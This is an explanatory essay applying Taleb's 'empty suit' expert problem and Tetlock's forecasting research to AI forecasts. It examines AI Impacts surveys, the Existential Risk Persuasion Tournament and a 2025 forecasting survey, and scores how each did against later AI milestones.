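# Taleb's "empty suit" expert problem and forecasts about AI

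## Taleb's argument and the studies behind it

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, uses the terms "expert problem" and "empty-suit problem" for professionals who pass for experts although their records show no special ability. *The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007), a book about rare events with very large consequences, applies the idea mainly to economists, political analysts and financial forecasters. Critics now make the same charge against people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), whether they are researchers answering surveys, competitors in forecasting tournaments or public commentators. Many of these critics never mention Taleb and argue from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which was also Taleb's best evidence.

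### The definition and the two cases

In the book's glossary, Taleb describes people who are no more skilled than the rest of the population, but whom others consider experts "against their empirical records". His examples include clinical psychologists, academic economists, statisticians, military analysts and chief executives. He says they dress up what they know in jargon and mathematics, and often wear expensive suits, hence the name.

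Taleb gives the reasoning behind the definition in the *Prologue*. He defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks explainable once it has happened. He thinks a small number of such events account for most of history, so anyone who cannot predict them cannot predict the course of history, however well they do in the ordinary months between. Forecasters' unawareness of their errors surprises him more than the size of the errors. His example is that institutions publish thirty-year projections of oil prices when nobody can forecast the price for next summer.

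The definition requires a track record, so a professional whose predictions nobody has ever checked does not yet count as an empty suit, because their skill is unknown. It also compares the expert with the general population, which is a lower bar than it may seem.

Chapter 10 of the book describes a mild and a severe form of the problem. In the mild form, the expert is competent but too sure of himself. A hernia surgeon, for example, knows more about hernias than almost anyone else but may still be badly wrong about the odds of a complication. In the severe form, the empty suit proper, the expert is arrogant and incompetent. Taleb advises people to accept a competent expert's procedures but question his confidence. On this advice, a patient would let the doctor treat the symptom but not rely on the doctor's odds that it isn't cancer.

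The mild case has some experimental support. Taleb cites a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic gave bookmakers the ten variables they considered most useful for predicting horse races, and then ten more. The extra data made the bookmakers markedly more confident but no more accurate. Introducing a book excerpt in strategy+business, Taleb suggested looking for experts who understand the limits of what they know, rather than doing without experts.

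### Things that move

Taleb found the research on when to trust experts confusing. Psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes had shown experts losing to simple formulas (the ratio of liquid assets to debt, for instance, does better than most credit analysts), while other researchers had shown people beating computers by intuition. James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) suggested that the findings differed because the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static domains, such as physicists.

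Taleb took over Shanteau's lists of professions that tend to have real expertise (livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors) and professions that tend not to (stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts). He concluded that "things that move" and so require knowledge of the future do not usually have experts, while things that stay put seem to have some. He exempted the weather and businesses that depend on short-term physical processes. Taleb added his main targets, economists, financial forecasters and political scientists, from his own reading of the literature; they are not on the list he credits to Shanteau.

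Shanteau's own account is more detailed than the rule. He set out the features of a task that go with good and poor performance by experts:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The subject matter is static | The subject matter changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behavior |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on it |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
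| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The exception for weather seems to follow from this list. The atmosphere moves, but meteorologists make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next day whether it was right. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner rank weather forecasters with professional bridge players among the best judges of their own uncertainty, and credit explicit predictions and quick feedback. They add that this skill did not extend to forecasts more than about a week ahead.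 Larrick and Feiler give similar conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter. They write that experience produces expertise only where feedback is immediate and accurate, which in turn requires a predictable task.

So "things that move" is shorthand for several conditions, and a field can meet some but not others, as AI forecasting does. Taleb later shifted to a different explanation. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Why Nassim Taleb Thinks Leaders Make Poor Decisions* (2018), his book *Skin in the Game* counts dentists, pilots and plumbers as real experts and sociologists and policy analysts as false ones, and the trouble with false experts is that they face no consequences for being wrong. This explanation is based on incentives rather than subject matter, so it may identify different people as false experts.

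### The cabdriver, and how to score a probability

Taleb has an easy test for an empty suit, which is to compare the expert's forecasts with those of a cabdriver who knows no economics and always predicts that the latest figure will repeat. If inflation was 3% last year, the cabdriver predicts 3% again. Suppose an economist predicts 4.5% and the figure comes out at 3.5%. The cabdriver was closer this time, and over enough forecasts their total errors will show whether the economist's knowledge adds anything. The cabdriver's prediction is a naive baseline, meaning a forecast that needs no expertise and is used to judge forecasts that supposedly do.

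The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud showed Taleb a summer intern's paper on two thousand predictions by security analysts. A forecaster who carried the last figures forward would not have done markedly worse than the analysts. Their predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual figures, which suggests that they were copying. Taleb also cites Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, who ran competitions between statistical forecasting methods and concluded that complex methods do not necessarily beat simple ones. Taleb admits that his own tests were informal and that he found few formal ones in finance, economics and politics.

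If the test ends in a tie between economist and cabdriver, that is a reason not to pay the economist, but it doesn't justify planning on the cabdriver's forecast. Taleb complains that forecasters miss the big jumps, and his example is a fall in interest rates from 6% to 1%, which is enough to ruin an otherwise good record. The cabdriver would have missed that fall too.

Many forecasts are probabilities, which need a different kind of scoring from forecasts of a figure. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if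 it does not. Ten such forecasts average 0.16 if eight of the events happen. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

(In the scoring of Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes, the organizers used the original Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", so its values on such questions are twice as large.)

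A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which events will happen. A good forecaster must also discriminate, giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A forecaster can also have a good average score and still forecast disasters badly. Suppose one question in a hundred concerns a catastrophe, and the catastrophe happens. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance ends up with an average score only 0.0017 better than one who gave it 1%, although the warning was ten times as strong. This is one reason Taleb later criticized forecasting tournaments.

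### Tetlock's study

The most thorough test of experts that Taleb could draw on was Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) traces the book to a 1984 committee meeting on American-Soviet relations, where Tetlock heard eminent specialists flatly contradict one another and ignore each other's arguments. Tetlock decided to score experts' predictions, which he calls an odd practice in the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*.

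He recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, with an average of more than twelve years in their specialties, and followed their forecasts for almost twenty years. The usual question offered three possible outcomes. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three by how likely each seemed. Gardner and Tetlock put the total number of predictions at some 28,000 and Taleb at around 27,000, while a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361. These figures agree if the largest counts each of the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,450.

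According to Gardner and Tetlock's summary, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts were also poorly calibrated, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance occurred. Having a doctorate or professorship added almost nothing to accuracy. *Everybody's an Expert* (Louis Menand, 2005) quotes Tetlock's view that contributors to top journals are no better than "attentive readers of the New York Times" at reading new situations, and that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

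The average combined two groups of experts, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one favorite analytical tool everywhere, kept the analysis simple, and readily called things certain or impossible. Foxes used many tools and sources, and often used words like "maybe" and "however". Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule too, though not by much. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Neither political ideology nor access to classified information separated the two groups.

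Taleb correctly reports the scale of Tetlock's study and its finding on credentials, but he is less reliable on what made some forecasters better than others. He writes that the harmful effect of reputation was the only regularity Tetlock found, yet two pages later he reports that hedgehogs did worse than foxes, which is also a regularity and, by Tetlock's account, the main one. That difference may partly explain the effect of reputation, since Taleb himself says hedgehogs are overrepresented among famous people because their ideas fit into sound bites. Taleb also uses "hedgehog" to mean someone betting on one big improbable event, whereas Tetlock means someone with one big idea about how the world works, and a person could easily be either without being the other.

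This slip affects the argument because leaving out the foxes makes political forecasting look like a clear instance of the severe case, a profession of empty suits. The foxes had a modest but real ability, so that part of the profession belongs nearer to the mild case.

Tetlock also studied how experts explained their misses, to learn why they kept believing in themselves despite such records. Taleb retells three of these explanations. The first is that the game turned out to be a different one. For example, a specialist on Soviet politics who missed the collapse can say that Moscow was hiding the state of the economy. The second is that the event was an outlier that no one in the field could have foreseen. Taleb sees that his own theory invites this excuse, and answers that anyone who accepts it should stop relying on predictions. The third is that the expert was almost right. Observers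 who in 1988 had thought the Communist Party safe in power were especially likely to believe that the 1991 coup had nearly succeeded, and would have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Tetlock's book also records the excuse of bad timing, from experts who insist that the event is still coming.

Any of these explanations can be true in a given case, but experts applied them selectively, crediting their correct forecasts to understanding and blaming their wrong ones on circumstances. Someone who does this gets no feedback even when the outcome is clear, and Shanteau thought feedback was one of the things an expert needs.

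### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought readers would draw the wrong lesson from it. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed to a rule in the book's methods appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. A question looks dumb to experts when they all agree on the answer. Caplan argued that by leaving out such questions, Tetlock had tested experts only at the limits of their knowledge, and had shown that they are overconfident about controversies, not about the core of their subject.

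Caplan went further in a review essay for the journal *Critical Review*, which he summarized in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. He called Tetlock's questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", the chimp being Tetlock's metaphor for random guessing. Sorting the possible answers into three sensible brackets already takes some expertise, and the chimp was given those brackets. Without them, a random guess at a growth rate might have been 40%. Caplan also drew attention to the book's one major comparison between experts and laypeople, in which psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts and also worse than the chimp.

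Taleb's definition requires that the supposed experts know no more than the general population, but in the one place where Tetlock checked, they did know more. Tetlock's study supports the narrower claim that specialists have hardly any advantage over people who follow the news closely.

Tetlock answered his critics in 2010, in a *Critical Review* symposium for the book's fifth anniversary, and returned to the subject with Gardner a year later. Gardner and Tetlock agree with Caplan that it is a mistake to use the results to justify "populist know-nothingism", citing the foxes as the reason. But they still hold that the predictive value of a doctorate or even a Nobel Prize is "disconcertingly close to zero", and that returns to knowledge start to shrink at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on the ground that a few simple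 principles serve policy better than a muddle of detail. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his defenses had already been considered in the book or the symposium.

Both sides seem to have a point about the choice of questions. A question that everyone gets right cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones, so comparing foxes with hedgehogs requires hard questions. But the average score on hard questions is a poor measure of how much a profession knows in total. Caplan's belief that experts would do very well on easy questions was untested, as the economist Robin Hanson remarked in a comment under the Econlib post.

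### Carrying the argument to another field

Taleb's definition of the expert problem depends on a track record, so a new group of forecasters can't be shown to have the problem just because they talk about the future. The record must consist of dated, specific predictions that someone has checked against outcomes, including the misses. It should also cover the whole group, not only its stars. Taleb makes this point about gamblers. Among enough beginners, someone will have a long winning streak by luck alone, so the odds have to be calculated from everyone who started. For the same reason, the group shouldn't be judged by the forecaster with the most embarrassing miss.

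The experts' record must then be compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether they appear skilled. Tetlock's experts did better than undergraduates, about as well as newspaper readers, and worse than a rule that extended the recent past. A forecast of "no change" is a sensible baseline for figures that stay around the same level. In a field with steady growth, that forecast is too easy to beat, and the fair baseline is a forecast that the trend will continue.

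Forecasters who do poorly against a fair baseline may only need better methods. Taleb's stronger conclusion, that people should stop relying on such forecasts and prepare to be wrong, also requires evidence that rare, large surprises dominate the field. That evidence can't come from the forecasting record alone. Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of *The Black Swan*, imagines a Californian who collects a dollar from a friend on every dry day and pays out a thousand when it rains. His record looks excellent for months, and only someone who also knows something about rain can see what is wrong with the bet.

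## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against events

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early case against AI experts in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, as had earlier forecasters whose dates had since passed.

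Armstrong and Sotala explained this with Shanteau's conditions for expertise, and thought AI prediction mostly had the features of tasks that experts do badly. They gave particular weight to feedback. A researcher who predicts AI in twenty years gets no feedback for twenty years, and then on only one prediction. But they thought an individual forecaster could improve by breaking the problem into parts.

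Their result does not show that AI experts are empty suits. Experts who knew nothing extra would give the same dates as everyone else, but many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so nobody could say whose were more accurate. Forecasts of smaller, nearer events can be scored sooner, and AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected many of them.

### The surveys and the framing gap

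AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences. The team repeated the survey in 2022 with nearly the same questions, and in 2023 expanded it to about 20,000 authors from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported both later rounds in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, when the newest answers were two years old.

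Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey method, that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not published them by mid-2026.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
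| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the first should bring the second with it, or nearly so. Yet respondents put full automation about seventy years later in 2016 and 2023, and about a century later in 2022. (The 2025 paper gives 2136 rather than 2138 for the first round, which makes no difference to the point.)

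AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted himself. Two random groups of this size should hold much the same views, so the gap has to come from the questions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences that might matter. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to date the automation of four particular jobs, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job may well lead someone to name a later date.

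Smaller changes to the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years, yet they expected the job of AI researcher to last another 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

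Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest were experts on something else, such as computer vision or robot arms, and probably worked out a date on the spot. The headline year also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the 2047 date as a key finding, while listing framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

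### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet. But respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander graded those predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

Alexander called the 2016 panel's accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, the panel dated six milestones too early and six too late, and its errors were small. Only one result fell outside the range the panel had given. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by the time he checked, and it hadn't. They had also predicted that AI would write a passable high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander scored as exactly right.

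The grading is rougher than this suggests, as Alexander concedes. He marks two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as reached when scoring the 2016 panel and as not reached when scoring the next one. The result for the essay forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Alexander used the median answer, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and got 2026, which would make the same panel's forecast three years too late.

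The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than it expected, and none arrived on time or late. For eight of the nine, the panel had put the chance of arriving that early below 10%. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, the AI Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the panel expected a poker program of that standard in 2027.

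Alexander considered whether respondents had just distrusted a question about something already done. ChatGPT provided a check because it came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The panel again picked Angry Birds as the next milestone, and the order in which it expected AI to do the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

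The count of nine early and none late exaggerates the failure, because the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could be late in 2023. A fairer test uses all 32 milestones. If forecasts are well calibrated, about one event in ten happens before the year to which the forecaster gave a 10% chance, which here would be about three milestones. Eight had already done so within a year of the survey. ChatGPT accounted for most of these, so they are closer to one large surprise, the kind Taleb says forecasters miss, than to eight separate ones.

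### A comfortable distance

Why would a second panel from the same field, answering the same questions, do so much worse? Alexander's suggestion is that respondents were mostly choosing a distance from the present that sounded reasonable. He starts from Platt's Law, named for Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to land about thirty years ahead. Thirty years is near enough to interest the listener and usually too far off to embarrass the forecaster. The law fits an older survey rather well. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and got even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. (The paper went online again in August 2025, which can make it look recent.)

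Suppose researchers say "about six years" to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. That answer points to 2022 if given in 2016, and to 2028 if given in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the earlier researcher will look prescient and the later one foolish, even though neither knew more than the other.

The answers do look like round numbers. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 median dates from 2016 fall exactly ten years ahead, and 16 of those from 2022 fall exactly five years ahead. But because ten years had shrunk to five, the expected date for many tasks slipped by one year in the six years between surveys. It would have slipped by six if respondents had kept giving the same number of years ahead. Across all the milestones the median slip was three years, which Alexander places halfway between keeping a fixed date and keeping a fixed number of years ahead.

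The idea fits the HLMI forecasts less well. The forecast date for even odds of HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months around ChatGPT's release. That date was 45 years away in the first survey and 24 years away in the third. This looks more like respondents keeping an old estimate until something startled them.

### Two forecasts about mathematics

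When Alexander wrote, the 2016 panel's most distant forecasts were still unresolved. The panel had predicted that by 2051 AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and that by 2066 it would prove new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals.

AI reached the Putnam standard 26 years ahead of the forecast. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

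The theorem forecast is harder to score. The milestone's full wording was stricter than Alexander's summary. It required AI to come up with both the theorems and the proofs, routinely and autonomously, so a single published proof would not meet the milestone.

The Putnam result is enough to overturn the "just right" verdict that Alexander gave the 2016 panel. One more early milestone barely changes the balance between early and late ones, but this forecast was off by 26 years, and no error in Alexander's 2023 tally was larger than about five. The verdict could only have covered forecasts of up to about ten years, because longer ones could not yet have been proved wrong unless their milestones came early.

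The 2022 panel, which looked much worse in 2023, was much closer on the Putnam. It had moved that date to 2027, the second-largest revision between the surveys, so the respondents had learned something from six years of progress. The largest revision moved the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, to 2037, but in 2023 respondents still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce such theorems.

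### The surveyors' replies

In 2017, Grace and colleagues anticipated this objection without mentioning Taleb. They asked why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress, and cited Tetlock's finding that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They also gave two reasons for optimism and one way to check the forecasts.

The first reason was that technical progress is steadier than politics. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but computer hardware, genome sequencing and solar power have improved at regular rates for long periods, and so had AI's performance in some areas, such as game playing and computer vision. Experts could use such trends, but the scored results give little sign that respondents did. People following trends would not have misdated things that had already happened, and should have ordered the milestones better than a correlation of 0.1 or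 0.2. Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that both AI experts' forecasts and Todd's own extrapolations of the trend had predicted slower progress than occurred.

The second reason was that an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than the forecast of a random individual. This is well established, and it probably explains part of the 2016 panel's success on nearby dates. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. In 2022 the respondents mostly erred in the same direction, so a larger sample would not have corrected the error. Averaging also can't show whether 2047 or 2116 is the better forecast.

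The forecasts could be checked against the milestones themselves, many of which would fall due within a decade and so provide "ground-truth evidence". This reply has held up best. It gave AI researchers a track record as a group, which Taleb's definition requires and most professions lack. It also supplied some of the feedback whose absence Armstrong and Sotala had blamed. But AI Impacts did not ask journalists or cabdrivers about the same 32 milestones. Without that comparison, the scores show that researchers forecast badly at longer range, but not that they forecast no better than other people. Alexander doubts that most journalists or technology executives would have dated the history essay to 2023.

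Most of Grace's 2025 FAQ concerns whether the respondents represent the field, and she makes a strong case that they do. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of that size. None of this shows that the forecasts are accurate, since a representative sample of researchers can still forecast badly. Grace herself lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and adds that individual answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth, whether or not the average is accurate.

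Grace also addresses the bluntest criticism of the survey, that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. This is in substance Taleb's complaint, though she doesn't attribute it to anyone. One of her two replies is that people used to say no one working in AI was worried about human extinction, and the survey shows this to be false, since the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. The reply is sound and requires no forecasting skill, because it is a claim about what researchers believe, but it gives no support to the 5% estimate itself.

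Grace also replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is acting on some view of the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Alexander similarly argues that people told "we don't know" tend to hear "not soon" or "very soon", whichever they already believed. Both may be right about how people behave, but a government need not rely entirely on the best available date. The panel's 2016 date for the Putnam was off by decades, and a government that had planned for the panel being wrong would have had some use for that plan by 2025.

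## Forecasting tournaments and scored panels

Tetlock's 2005 study found that political experts forecast badly on average, but that some did better than others. In his next project, he tried to find the better forecasters. When people answer hundreds of questions that resolve within months, their scores soon begin to distinguish skill from luck, and an employer can choose forecasters by record rather than by title. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys were not selected this way.

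The main test came in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the organizers wanted questions of middling difficulty, so they picked events that question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Examples were the fall of the Assad regime in 2013 and a given number of casualties in a naval clash in the South China Sea. Over four years and more than 400 questions, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. The competitors included an official control group, rival research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information.

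The team owed its lead to picking talented people, training them and combining their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who finished in the top 2% in one of the tournament's years. It cites evidence that these people stayed accurate over several years, which lucky guessers would not have done. So forecasting skill exists, at least for geopolitical questions a few months ahead. But the people who had it were mostly talented generalists, so the result gives little reason to trust specialists' forecasts.

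### The quarrel over rare events

Taleb had used Tetlock's earlier work as evidence, but he rejected superforecasting. In a 2022 paper, he and his co-authors called it a "masquerade". They objected, as quoted by Tetlock and colleagues, that tournaments are the wrong tool for estimating a survival function, which gives the chance that a loss will exceed any given size. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data.

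A yes-or-no question about whether war will break out resolves "yes" whether the war kills fifty thousand people or fifty million. Tetlock and colleagues also state Taleb's broader objection fairly. They write that slightly better forecasts of next year's global temperature are worth nothing if the forecasters miss a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a sudden three-degree jump.

Tetlock and his coauthors reply that they never set out to measure the risks Taleb worries about, and that their work and his complement each other. They compare forecasting to an alarm: better forecasters can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms, but policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, when both groups catch half of the real events, superforecasters raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where no event occurs, compared with 31% for ordinary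 forecasters. On this view, a government might want both Tetlock's more accurate alarm and the lower threshold Taleb favors for setting it off.

The same illustration can also be read in Taleb's favor. To catch 99% of real events, superforecasters would have to raise false alarms in 90% of the cases where nothing happens, and ordinary forecasters in 96%, so the superforecasters' lead shrinks from 15 points to 6. These curves are for events of middling probability. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. They also say that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle tail risks, and that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about them.

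Tetlock and colleagues make a stronger argument about precaution. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous and want to reserve precaution for systemic risks. But calling a warning frivolous means judging it improbable. Without such judgments, Tetlock and colleagues argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Their argument seems right, though sorting serious warnings from silly ones takes much less precision than telling 1% from 10%.

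They also accuse Taleb of shifting his standard of proof. In 2007 he praised Tetlock's study, which used Brier scores, for showing that experts were poorly calibrated. They ask why the same scoring can't show that other people are well calibrated. In a 2020 tweet, now collected on Taleb's website, Tetlock wrote that the earlier book fit Taleb's worldview and *Superforecasting* undercut it. The accusation may have some merit, but the two results are not symmetrical. An expert's failure on ordinary questions is a good reason to distrust him on hard ones, but a forecaster who does well on ordinary questions may still fail on rare disasters.

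Tetlock had a personal stake in the quarrel, since he and Taleb had tried to write a paper together in 2013 and fallen out. "Where are Nassim Taleb's data?" he asked in another tweet, and the 2022 paper challenges Taleb to be as open about the results of his tail-risk hedging strategies as IARPA was about its forecasts. The request is fair by Taleb's own standard. But a hedge against crashes loses a little money in most months and pays out rarely, so a few years of returns would be weak evidence for or against the strategy.

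### The tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and several of his collaborators work on forecasting methods, took the tournament format to much longer-range questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

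| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave the event a 2.3% probability, for a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. The experts' probability was almost four times as high, yet their score is only 0.12 better. Logarithmic scoring, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest for rare catastrophes, separates such forecasts more sharply. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened,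 which is 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 6.91, although its Brier score would have been only about 0.04 worse than the superforecasters'.

About one in 43 events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will happen, so the Olympiad result alone would not show poor calibration. But neither group gave any of the four outcomes as much as a 50% chance. The misses probably share a cause, though, since language models improved faster than almost everyone expected.

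The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, so they were more accurate than experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

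Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. So these experts are not empty suits by Taleb's definition. But they failed his cabdriver test, because individual forecasters beat neither a prediction of "no change" nor a simple extension of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend.

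The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. But when the first scores came in, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

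### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The tournament's forecasters may have been too skeptical about AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey for 2025 that attracted a very different group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the answers of the survey's 421 respondents. Most had come through the site's newsletter and social media posts. Most had also worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

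| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
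| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

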